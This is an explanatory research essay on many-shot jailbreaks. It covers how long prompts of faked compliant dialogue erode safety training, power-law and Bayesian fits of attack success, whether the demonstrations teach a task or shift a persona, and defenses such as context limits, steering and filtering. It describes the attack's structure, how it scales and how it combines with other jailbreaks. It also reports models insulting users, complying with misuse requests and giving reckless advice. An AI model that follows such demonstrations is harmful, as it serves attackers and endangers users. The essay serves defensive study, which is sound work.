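# Defending against many-shot jailbreaks: how the choice changes if harmful examples teach a task or shift the model's persona

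## What a many-shot jailbreak is, and two accounts of why it works

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A chat assistant is a language model whose prompt is formatted as a dialogue, in which the model writes the assistant's turns.

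Developers train such a model in two broad stages. The first, on a very large body of text, leaves it able to continue almost any sort of document, including rude or dangerous ones. The second narrows what it tends to write. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample dialogues, and in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Safety training is the part of the second stage that deals with harm, and its most visible result is that the assistant refuses requests such as help with a weapon. But safety training mostly just makes harmful answers unlikely. The model can usually still write them, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to do so.

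Many-shot jailbreaks also rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a prompt lists ten film reviews, each followed by a one-word verdict, and ends with an eleventh review. The model will supply a verdict without being told to. Each example is called a shot, or demonstration. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) says this ability was first shown in GPT-3 and notes that researchers still dispute how it works. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applies the term more broadly, to include a model's use of a language that it first encounters in the prompt.

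### The attack

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used in-context learning to counteract safety training by prompting models with hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behavior. The prompt contains an invented dialogue in which an assistant repeatedly does what developers trained the real one not to do, followed by the attacker's actual request. The model still refuses when the dialogue has only a handful of these exchanges, but it tends to comply when there are enough of them.

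The attack only works on models that can take in a long prompt. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a model at the start of 2023 could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million or more. Most of the paper's experiments used Claude 2.0, one of Anthropic's own models.

Anil and colleagues tried the attack with three kinds of questions: requests for help with misuse, such as weapons and disinformation; yes-or-no questions that probe for malign traits such as psychopathy; and ordinary questions, where they tested whether the model would insult the user. In the insult case, for example, a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the assistant sneers at him for not knowing. Another user asks about the capital of Peru and is also insulted. After many such exchanges, a user asks about train times, and a normally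 polite model replies with an insult.

On the misuse and insult tasks, the attack failed with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers to the misuse requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions and the insults, Claude 2.0 adopted the unwanted behavior almost completely. The team also used the personality questions to compare five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B), and around 128 shots were enough for the attack to work on all of them. A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code and a public benchmark, HarmBench. Many-shot prompts had a higher attack success rate (the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer) than the other jailbreaks in that benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

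### The power law

Success rates are a blunt instrument when an attack almost never succeeds, so Anil and colleagues also read off the probability that the model gave to the harmful answer. They found that it follows a simple curve:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful answer after n demonstrations, and E is an average over many requests. The left side is large when the harmful answer is improbable and falls toward zero as it becomes certain. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it drops, and K is the floor the curve approaches as the prompt grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C sets the intercept and α sets the slope.

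In an invented example with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the left side is 8 after one shot, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3,000. After 16 shots the left side is 2 and the probability is about 14%. The probability rises to 37% after 64 shots and 61% after 256. A tester who stopped at one or two shots and counted successes would probably see none, even though the probability was already rising.

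The two parameters also differ greatly in how many more shots an attacker needs when a defender raises the curve. In the invented example, 64 shots bring the left side down to 1. Doubling C raises the number needed to reach the same point to 256, while halving α raises it to 4,096. The exponent therefore matters a lot to defenders, and it was bad news that further safety training in the 2024 experiments mainly raised the intercept.

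Model size affected the exponent. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster in context, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of harm. Changing the layout of the dialogue shifted the intercept but had little effect on the exponent.

Anil and colleagues then looked at six question sets unrelated to harm, including trivia and common sense. Performance on these also improved with the number of examples, following power laws. They took this as some evidence that the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning share mechanisms. They reasoned that if the same circuits produce both, it may be hard to protect a model from the attack without weakening its ability to learn from examples.

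A shared curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, though. In their theoretical work, the researchers studied simplified models built around induction heads, components that find an earlier stretch of text resembling the current one and copy what came next. Two distinct mechanisms of this sort produced power laws. The power law can be used to forecast how many shots an attack will need, but not to determine what the shots do inside the model.

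### What is known of newer models

Developers have since replaced Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, and Anthropic had already put mitigations in place on its own systems when it published the attack. But *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later, small open model from Meta.

More recent open models vary in how well they resist many-shot jailbreaks. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four of them up to 128 demonstrations and then put 1,404 harmful requests to each. Google's Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3.1-32B refused less and less as the share of harmful demonstrations grew, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing almost throughout. Dai and Patel speculate that OpenAI trained it specifically against many-shot prompts. The result shows that a model can resist at least the prompts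 in this study, at lengths that were enough to jailbreak the models of 2024.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that, for prompts that can combine text with images, harmful answers still became more frequent with more demonstrations on every commercial model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. *JailMeter* (2026) studied jailbreaks in general, across 11 methods and 12 Llama and GPT models, and found that they tended to succeed less often on newer models. These findings are compatible because a model can start with a much lower rate of harmful answers and still produce them more often as demonstrations are added.

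### The task account and the persona account

Why should a few hundred rude replies make a polite model rude?

On the task account, the demonstrations teach or cue a rule for getting from an input to an output, without changing the model's character. In the insult case the rule is "reply with an insult", and in the misuse case it is something like "answer whatever comes". The model might work out the rule from the examples, or the examples might only select a rule it already had from training. Both versions count as the task account here, and research on ordinary in-context learning gives some support to each. As Dai and Patel recount, some experiments found that correct answers in the examples matter less than the examples' general format, while others found that correctness can matter a lot.

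The persona account treats the demonstrations as evidence about who is speaking. A model trained on human writing has met every kind of speaker, and to predict the next line of a dialogue it helps to know which kind this one is. Two hundred sneering replies make a patient, courteous speaker very unlikely and a hostile one very likely. The model therefore continues as a hostile speaker would, and the insult about train times comes out as one symptom among others. ("Infers a hostile speaker" is shorthand for a shift in probabilities. The account does not require that the model have beliefs in the way a person does.)

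Both accounts predict the next insult, but they differ on what else the model will do in that conversation. If it has learned only the rule, it should still give the correct train times along with the abuse, and it should answer normally when asked a question the rule does not apply to. If it has taken on a hostile character, it might also give careless advice, or express contempt for people when asked for its views. These predictions follow from the definitions, not from measurements.

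The distinction between the two accounts is blurry. "Reply with an insult" is a narrow rule, but "do the reverse of what a good assistant would do" is also a rule, and a model that followed it everywhere would be hard to tell from a different character. Anil and colleagues report a result that I do not think favors either account. Demonstrations that all concerned discrimination did not get Claude 2.0 to comply with requests about deception, but demonstrations from a wide range of other topics did, even though none of them involved deception. This could be because narrow examples teach a narrow rule and varied ones a broad rule, as the task account suggests, or because varied misconduct is better evidence of a bad character than one repeated vice, as the persona account suggests.

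The layout experiments are compatible with a persona account, although at first they look like a more promising test of it. Anil and colleagues ran them on the insult set, and in one version they swapped the labels, so that the user's label stood over the assistant's lines. If the persona depended on the label, the swap should have disrupted the attack, but it did not. However, they also found that over many demonstrations the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the standard ones. The model seems to work out who is speaking from the dialogue itself, so a persona may not depend on the labels.

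The shape of the learning curve doesn't help distinguish the two accounts either. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissistic or Machiavellian one, and its behavior changed slowly, then quickly, and then leveled off. They saw similar dynamics in a test with no persona, in which the model had to label the sentiment of financial news with the usual labels switched around. They describe the examples as accumulating evidence for a "concept", which is a persona in most of their tests, but their mathematics works equally well when the concept is a rule.

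Both accounts could be partly true. A short run of insults might cue the model to follow a rule, and a longer run might also shift its persona. The main effect might also differ between models.

A third possibility is that the model stops recognizing the request as harmful. On this view, the request no longer triggers refusal, even though the model has learned no rule about compliance and its character is unchanged. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, report that the internal representation of a fixed harmful request drifts toward the region of benign requests as demonstrations accumulate.

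Detecting harm and refusing may be separate steps, however. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found different internal directions for the two, and that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still largely detects the harm. *HARC* (2026) likewise found that the two directions diverge in some layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposed that some successful jailbreaks exploit this gap. A model that stops refusing may therefore still detect the harm, but whether this happens with many-shot prompts is a further question.

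This third view explains, at most, the part of the attack that involves harmful requests. It doesn't explain the insult example, because a question about train times is harmless and the model cannot be misreading a dangerous request as a safe one. The insult must come from something else, such as a rule the model has inferred, a character it has adopted, or perhaps a failure to detect that the reply itself is hurtful.

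### From mechanism to defense

If the mechanism were known, it would seem natural to choose a defense to match. Written out, the argument is short:

1. The attack works mainly through one mechanism.
2. A defense works best when it acts on the mechanism through which the attack works.
3. So knowing the mechanism tells a developer which defense to choose.

On the task account, a developer who wanted to stop the insults would try to weaken the rule the model follows, for instance with training that weakens the link between harmful requests and compliant answers. On the persona account, the developer would watch for a shift toward a hostile character and try to keep the original one in place.

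Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and the word "mainly" allows for a mixture of mechanisms as long as one dominates. The premise is harder to defend if the mechanism varies between models, and there is some evidence that it might. Dai and Patel combined harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which the assistant helps with an innocent request. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, the harmless examples made later compliance with harmful requests less likely, which Dai and Patel read as reinforcement of a helpful and harmless persona. In OLMo-3.1-32B they made no significant difference, and in GPT-OSS-20B they raised compliance very slightly. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenge the premise more radically. They conclude, largely from prompts that also contained a malicious instruction, that the length of the context matters more than the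 content of the examples.

Premise 2 has a counterexample in limiting the length of the context window, which Anthropic describes as the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. If the window holds only three exchanges, two hundred insults will not fit, so it doesn't matter whether they would have taught the model a rule or changed its character. The same is true of any defense that keeps the demonstrations from reaching the model. The premise is more plausible for defenses that let the demonstrations through and try to change their effect.

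Even if both premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because the defense that best stops the attack might also do the most damage elsewhere. A shorter context window is again a clear example, since it stops every honest user from working with long documents. Acting on the exact mechanism could do just as much damage if a model uses the same mechanism to learn the pattern in ten film reviews. A developer has to weigh the protection against the damage, and knowing the mechanism isn't enough to do that.

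Nobody appears to have compared the defenses head to head in a way that would separate the two accounts. Researchers have mostly measured how often an attack succeeds with and without a given defense. Those measurements don't establish whether a defense worked by keeping the model from learning a rule or by keeping its persona stable, and a defense can work for reasons its designers did not have in mind.

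## Prior and evidence: what each kind of defense can change

A developer can ask what a defense changes without knowing why the demonstrations work. A polite model starts out very unlikely to insult a user, but each insulting exchange in the prompt makes the next insult more likely. A defense could lower the initial probability of an insult, reduce the effect of each exchange, or keep some exchanges from reaching the model. Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula that can express all three changes and gives the number of demonstrations at which the unwanted behavior becomes more likely than the trained one.

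### Deriving the formula

The formula starts from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Let c be a concept such as "the speaker is hostile", and let c′ stand for its absence. The odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of c′, so a probability of 1 in 5 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule says:

odds of c given x = prior odds of c × P(x | c) / P(x | c′)

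The prior odds measure how much more or less likely c is than c′ before any demonstration. The fraction is the evidence, which measures how much better c predicts the demonstrations than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum. The log odds are negative while c is less likely than c′ and reach zero when the two are equally likely.

To derive the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues first assume that each demonstration lowers the log probability of any concept it conflicts with by a fixed amount. In a many-shot jailbreak, every demonstration fits c and conflicts with c′, so the evidence for c would grow in proportion to N, the number of demonstrations. But earlier work, including the power law of Anil and colleagues, suggested slower growth. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the contribution of the nth demonstration shrink as 1/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The N contributions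 then add up to roughly γN^(1−α), where γ is the weight of the evidence. If α is 0.5, four times as many demonstrations provide only twice as much evidence.

A larger exponent here slows the attack down because later demonstrations add less, whereas a larger α in the power law made the attack work faster.

The last term covers activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) to change its behavior. Bigelow and colleagues found the direction by averaging the activations for answers that fit a persona and subtracting the average for answers that don't. They assume the model represents the concept along a straight line, in which case moving the activations m steps in that direction changes the log odds by a·m, where a is a constant. The change is the same whatever the prompt contains, so they count it as a change to the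 prior.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives some independent support for this treatment. In the simplified model it analyzes, steering reweights each token's probability by an exponential factor, so the log odds between any two tokens shift in proportion to the steering strength.

The complete formula is:

log odds of the behavior = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). As L increases, this probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off.

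The crossover point N* is the number of demonstrations at which the log odds reach zero. At that point the evidence exactly cancels the other two terms, so γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b), and solving for N gives:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

### How well it fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five sets of personality questions. Three sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. These two views are not necessarily harmful, but safety training tends to suppress them. Each set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fits the persona is "no" for half of them, so a model can't match the persona by agreeing with everything.

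They varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and the steering strength in both directions, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly drawn prompts for each combination. They then fitted just four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to the 725 averages for each set of questions. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighboring steering strengths and predicted those results from the rest.

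The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior, and 0.97 for the crossover points. On two other models of similar size, the correlations were 0.98 overall and 0.91 for the crossover points (Qwen-2.5-7B), and 0.97 for both (Gemma-2-9B). The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model that needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

These numbers are impressive for a formula with four parameters, but the test was fairly narrow. The held-out data had new steering strengths, but the researchers had already used the same questions and prompt lengths in fitting. The test didn't cover a new kind of attack or a prompt of a thousand demonstrations. Many of the averages are also on the plateau near 100%, which makes a high overall correlation easier to get. The crossover points are therefore a better test, and they are also what a defender most wants to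 predict.

The formula also describes averages better than individual prompts, which matters when an attacker can write many prompts and keep the best one. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on how models track the emotional tone of stories, notes that evidence in free text accumulates so unevenly that it is hard to model directly. A uniform list of yes-or-no answers is easier to model than invented dialogues about weapons or fraud, which vary more from one exchange to the next.

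Steering's effect on the log odds was close to linear only at moderate strengths. Stronger steering moved the answers toward a 50-50 split between yes and no, even after many demonstrations, so a defender who steers too hard away from a bad persona could make the model answer at random. In a few models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

### Three defenses in numbers

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. (These values and the figures derived from them are invented for illustration.) Without demonstrations, the model would misbehave about once in 400 tries. The crossover point is (6/1)² = 36 demonstrations.

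A developer could respond in several ways:

- Steering worth −3 lowers the total prior to −9, so N* = 9² = 81.
- Halving γ means that each demonstration counts half as much, so N* = (6/0.5)² = 144.
- A filter that lets one demonstration in ten through leaves the model's own crossover at 36, but the attacker now has to send 360.

The table gives the probability of the unwanted behavior in each case. Bigelow and colleagues tested only steering. The other two lines follow from their formula.

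| Demonstrations sent | No defense | Steering worth −3 | γ halved | Filter passes 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 36 | 50% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 88% | 27% | 12% | 3.0% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% | 9.9% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 58% |

Steering and halving γ give the same result at 36 demonstrations. Steering protects better with fewer demonstrations, and halving γ protects better with more. A researcher who compared the two at a single prompt length could therefore rank either one first. The ranking also depends on the choice of threshold. For a request about weapons, even a 1% chance of compliance may be too much. The model reaches 1% after 2 demonstrations without a defense, 8 with γ halved, and about 19 with steering.

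A developer can't tell from the crossover point alone whether a defense has changed the prior or γ, because the crossover depends on the two only through their ratio. Steering worth −6 would double the total prior to −12 and move the crossover to 144, exactly as halving γ does. To tell the two apart, the developer has to look at the rest of the curve, especially the point with no demonstrations, where changing γ has no effect.

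A filter is even harder to identify from the outside, because with these values, passing one demonstration in ten has the same effect on the curve as dividing γ by about 3.2, the square root of ten. But whatever the values of b, γ and α, a filter that passes one demonstration in ten multiplies the crossover by ten, provided the attacker can't find demonstrations that it misses more often.

### Why a lower prior only delays the attack

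The evidence term grows without limit as long as α is below 1 and γ is above zero, so it will eventually outweigh any fixed, finite change to the prior. Suppose the developer in the example lowered the total prior from −6 to −100. The unwanted behavior's initial probability would be less than 1 in 10^43, but the crossover would still come at 10,000 demonstrations, which would take a prompt of a million tokens at 100 tokens per demonstration.

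Anil and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) with a similar implication. If a language model does Bayesian inference over its context, then for any behavior the model is capable of, some long enough prompt will bring it out.

Halving γ doesn't remove the attack either. Reducing γ to zero for harmful demonstrations would help more, because they would then carry no evidence. Another option is to make their contributions shrink faster than 1/n, so that the total approaches a ceiling. A prior low enough to withstand that much evidence would then hold at any length. To test whether training can change the slope in such a way, researchers have tried unlearning harmful mappings and training on attack examples.

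Delaying the crossover may be enough for a developer, because the attack fails in practice if it needs more demonstrations than fit in the prompt. Anil and colleagues concede that raising the intercept of their power law might be enough for models with a limited context, but they worried that an attacker can combine methods. When they also asked for answers to begin with a compliant phrase, a known separate jailbreak, harmful responses became more likely at every prompt length. In the invented example, a second jailbreak worth +3 would lower the crossover from 36 to 9, and steering worth −3 would then only restore it to 36. A second method doesn't always help this much. Anil and colleagues also tried adding strings of characters optimized to make the model comply, which had a drastic effect without demonstrations but a much smaller one in long prompts.

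The argument about delay also assumes that the developer's correction is fixed, but steering could get stronger as the conversation moves toward the unwanted behavior. In the formula, a correction that always canceled the accumulated evidence would keep the log odds where they started, however many demonstrations the attacker sent. In the example, that correction would be −20 at 400 demonstrations, nearly seven times the −3 above. It isn't clear that the model would still be coherent at that strength, given how steering broke down in the experiments.

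The developer can also add harmless demonstrations as evidence for c′. In the derivation by Bigelow and colleagues, a demonstration that fits c′ cancels one that fits c, so a prompt with h harmful and g harmless demonstrations gives evidence of γ(h − g)/(h + g)^α. In the invented case, adding 20 harmless examples moves the crossover from 36 harmful demonstrations to 80. This again only delays the attack, unless the developer adds examples as fast as the attacker does. The cancellation is also less well supported than the rest of the formula, because all the demonstrations in their experiments fitted the same concept. Dai and Patel did mix the two kinds, and found that harmless examples reduced compliance in two models but not in two others, so simple cancellation can't be right for all models.

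### What safety training changed in practice

Most safety training takes place long before anyone sends an attack, so it matters whether it lowers the prior, reduces the weight of the evidence, or does both. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used a similar formula to find out. They take the model to be weighing up several possible tasks, and predict how likely it finds the next example after n examples of one of them:

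P(next example) = [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn)]

ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, and P₊ is the probability that this task gives to a single example. ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for the alternatives, and K is an efficiency factor that sets how much the model learns from each example. The fraction is a weighted average of P₊ and P₋, and as n grows, nearly all the weight moves to the demonstrated task.

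The log odds of the demonstrated task are therefore log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn·log(P₊/P₋). This has the same structure as the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, with the first term as the prior and K·log(P₊/P₋) in place of γ, but here the evidence grows in proportion to n, as though α were zero. Lowering the prior then delays the crossover by fewer examples. With b = −6 and γ = 1, the crossover would come after 6 examples, and each further reduction of 3 in b would delay it by only 3 more.

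Arora and colleagues first tested their law on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They trained small language models from scratch on sequences from five hidden Markov models, simple random processes that produce symbols in different patterns. All five were equally common in the training data, and the priors estimated with the law were roughly equal too. When they fitted the law to only the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest with a lower average error than three rival curves, including the power law.

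They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models on one of the five processes, and tested whether examples in the prompt could bring back the other four. A small amount of fine-tuning strongly shifted the prior toward the chosen process but left the models' knowledge of the others largely intact. Heavier fine-tuning also eroded that knowledge. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted.

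Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favor one over the other, gave different results. It changed the models' knowledge of all five processes, including the favored one, and all the curves fitted less well as training went on. So whether training after the first stage changes only the prior depends on the method and on how much of it the developer uses.

The experiment most relevant to jailbreaks compared the Base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which went through only the first stage of training, with the Instruct version, which went through both. Arora and colleagues tested both versions on three of the personality traits that Bigelow and colleagues used, and on harmful requests from HarmBench. Instruct had a lower prior for the unsafe behavior in every test. But with enough demonstrations, the unsafe task's probability under the law approached its maximum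 in both versions. Arora and colleagues concluded that alignment had reduced the prior probability of harmful behavior but not how readily the model learned it from context.

This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that further safety training in Claude raised the intercept of the power law but did not change the exponent. Similar results from two models and two formulas make the conclusion more credible.

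However, the second half of the conclusion is stronger than the fitted values warrant. If training had changed only the prior, the efficiency factor K should have been about the same in both versions. On the three personality tests, K was less than half as large in Instruct as in Base (0.067 against 0.160 for Machiavellianism, for example). On the harmful requests, it was more than twice as large in Instruct (0.035 against 0.015). The weight of a demonstration also depends on P₊ and P₋, but P₊ differed between the versions too. The safer reading is that safety training lowered the prior and may have changed how fast the model learned the behavior in context, but did not stop it from learning.

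The law also fitted worst on the harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the typical error was 19% of the average probability on these requests, compared with about 2% on the personality questions. In some smaller models, the error was nearly as large as the average or larger. The rival curves usually did no better. For these requests, Arora and colleagues measured only the probability that a reply would open with a compliant phrase, rather than scoring complete answers. A model can open that way and still say nothing useful to an attacker.

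Their comparison also covers only one pair of models, both from 2024. GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly all of Dai and Patel's prompts, which contained up to 128 demonstrations. Training could have reduced γ in this model, but the model could equally have a very low prior and a crossover somewhere beyond 128 demonstrations. The refusals alone don't show which explanation is correct, because both predict a flat line over that range.

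### The same curve for a rule and a persona

Both the prior and the evidence belong in the formula, whichever account of the attack is right. The model has some prior for the rule "reply with an insult" and some prior for a hostile speaker, and the same insults are evidence for either.

Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model in their test with switched sentiment labels, which involves no persona. They built a steering direction from the difference between the usual and switched labels, and varied its strength along with the number of demonstrations. The formula again predicted the model's behavior well, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out steering strengths. The model needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas, but its behavior followed the same kind of curve.

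So an S-shaped curve that shifts under steering can't be a sign of a changed persona. Successful steering also can't show that a defender has restored a character, since a direction for a labeling rule worked in the same way. To defend a model, a developer might subtract a persona vector, which is a direction that tracks a character trait, or a task vector, which is an activation pattern that carries a demonstrated task. The formula would treat either subtraction as a change in a·m.

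Even on the personality questions, the model could be following a rule rather than adopting a persona, since "give the opposite of your usual answer" produces almost the same replies as a psychopathic persona. Arora and colleagues describe these personality traits as tasks and fit them with the same law they use for common-sense questions.

A good fit also does not establish that the model is doing Bayesian inference. In the tests on real language models, most of the differences between the Bayesian law and its rivals were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners. A developer can still use the formula to forecast when a defense will fail. But to find out whether c is a rule or a character, the developer has to test the model on something the demonstrations did not cover, where the two would lead to different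 answers.

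## Tests that could tell a learned task from a changed persona

Besides asking an attacked model new questions, a researcher can change its activations and see whether the attack still works. That requires knowing where the model represents the demonstrated task, and most of the evidence on this comes from harmless tasks.

### Finding the task inside the model

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used prompts that list words with their opposites and end with a new word. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token across many of these prompts. They then gave the model GPT-J a new word with no examples and added the average to its hidden state, and GPT-J produced the opposite 24% of the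 time.

They got a stronger effect by finding the components that carry the task. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and GPT-J has 448 of them. Todd and colleagues tested each head as follows:

1. They averaged the head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model could no longer work out the task.
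3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, but replaced this one head's output with the average from step 1.

The head's effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

effect = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, the researchers kept the ten attention heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector, a kind of task vector. Across six tasks, including translation and naming capitals, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, where they used 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only items that the model got right with ten examples, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector recovers.

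Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a later computation and doesn't contain the answer itself. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in Gemma-1 2B, where some of the features they identified detect which task the examples show and others start its execution. Disabling the detecting features also disabled the executing ones.

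Whether a hidden state can induce a task also depends on which token it comes from. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) took hidden states from different tokens of a prompt with examples and inserted them into a prompt without any. In Gemma 3 models, the state at the colon just before an answer restored the task, but the states at most other formatting tokens did not. A simple classifier could still identify the task from activations throughout the prompt.

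These experiments used harmless tasks, mostly with very short answers. Anil and colleagues did borrow the idea for one of the simplified models behind their power law. In that model, a single head averages information from all the shots into one vector. They left it to future work to test whether real models behave this way.

### Recognizing a task or learning one

Examples can point to a task the model can already do or supply a mapping it doesn't know. To label film reviews as positive or negative, the model mostly needs to recognize the task. If the prompt calls good films "negative" and bad ones "positive", the model has to learn the mapping from the examples. One sign of recognition is that the model performs well even when the example labels are random. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did this on common tasks.

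Answering a question looks much more like recognition. Chat models already answer harmless questions, and the demonstrations in a jailbreak cover requests other than the final one. When Claude 2.0 helped with deception after demonstrations that never mentioned deception, the prompt can't have taught it the answer, so the demonstrations must have made it use knowledge it already had.

Still, a model might have to learn to answer harmful requests, since safety training taught it the opposite. Chen and colleagues argue that the process is closer to learning, deriving from a first-order approximation that harmful demonstrations shift the model's activations much as a small step of training on those examples would. This would explain why the model's internal representation of a harmful request drifts as demonstrations accumulate. But this result doesn't establish what the model learns, because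 training on harmful examples could also change its persona.

In the models Dai and Patel tested, the share of harmful demonstrations made a difference even when the total number of demonstrations was fixed. The rule in those models therefore can't simply be "the assistant complies", because under that rule an answer to a harmless request should count as much as an answer to a harmful one. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* likewise found that attacks succeeded more often as the harmful share grew.

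Training may teach models to distinguish harmless demonstrations from harmful ones. Dai and Patel found that harmless demonstrations increased compliance with harmful requests in an earlier version of OLMo-3.1-32B that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. The effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers. These results fit either a change of persona or a narrower rule, such as "answer harmful requests too".

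### Four tests and their predictions

The table gives the result that a simple version of each account predicts.

| Test | Task account | Persona account | Tried on many-shot jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a kind of harm absent from the demonstrations | Compliance spreads only as far as the rule, so narrow examples have narrow effects | Compliance spreads even from narrow examples, if they suggest a generally bad character | Yes |
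| Check unrelated traits, such as tone or self-description | They stay the same | They change too | Apparently not, but there are related experiments |
| Remove the task vector | The attack fails | The attack still works | Apparently not |
| Hold the persona direction fixed | The attack still works | The attack fails | Apparently not |

### Harms absent from the demonstrations

Anil and colleagues tested different sets of demonstrations on requests for deception. Demonstrations about discrimination failed, but varied demonstrations that left out deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. The researchers also left out each of their four categories of misuse in turn. This made the attack less effective in most cases, but harmful answers still grew more common as they added demonstrations.

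The failure of the narrow demonstrations is evidence against a persona account in which any vice implies all the others. It is weaker evidence against an account in which the model infers a more specific character, since a bigoted person may not also be a swindler.

The comparison may also have changed the form of the answers, not just their topic. In the sample data that Anil and colleagues print, the discriminatory answer argues for an opinion, while the answers from the other categories give numbered instructions. If these samples are typical, the narrow prompt contained few examples of instructions, which are what a request for help with deception calls for.

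A better experiment would vary the assistant's apparent character separately from the range of topics. One prompt could show an openly malicious assistant answering harmful requests about a single topic, and another could show a neutral assistant answering harmful requests about many. The persona account predicts that the first prompt will make the model comply with harmful requests on more new topics, while the task account predicts that the second will.

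### Traits unrelated to the demonstrations

The closest evidence on unrelated traits comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which examples of bad behavior in one narrow area lead a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning, but examples in a prompt can also cause it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight examples of an assistant offering reckless advice about money or extreme sports. For comparison, they presented the same advice as reference documents.

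They then asked 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the financial demonstrations and 31.4% after the sports ones. With documents, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%. In a related test, the model advised someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off contact with friends and family at home.

The effect extended to philosophy and creative writing. A rule as narrow as "recommend risky investments" can't easily explain that, but a broader one, such as "continue in this style and attitude", would. When Liu and colleagues added that instruction, even the harmful documents caused widespread misalignment, while safe documents caused none. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce this result, and don't claim to have identified a single mechanism.

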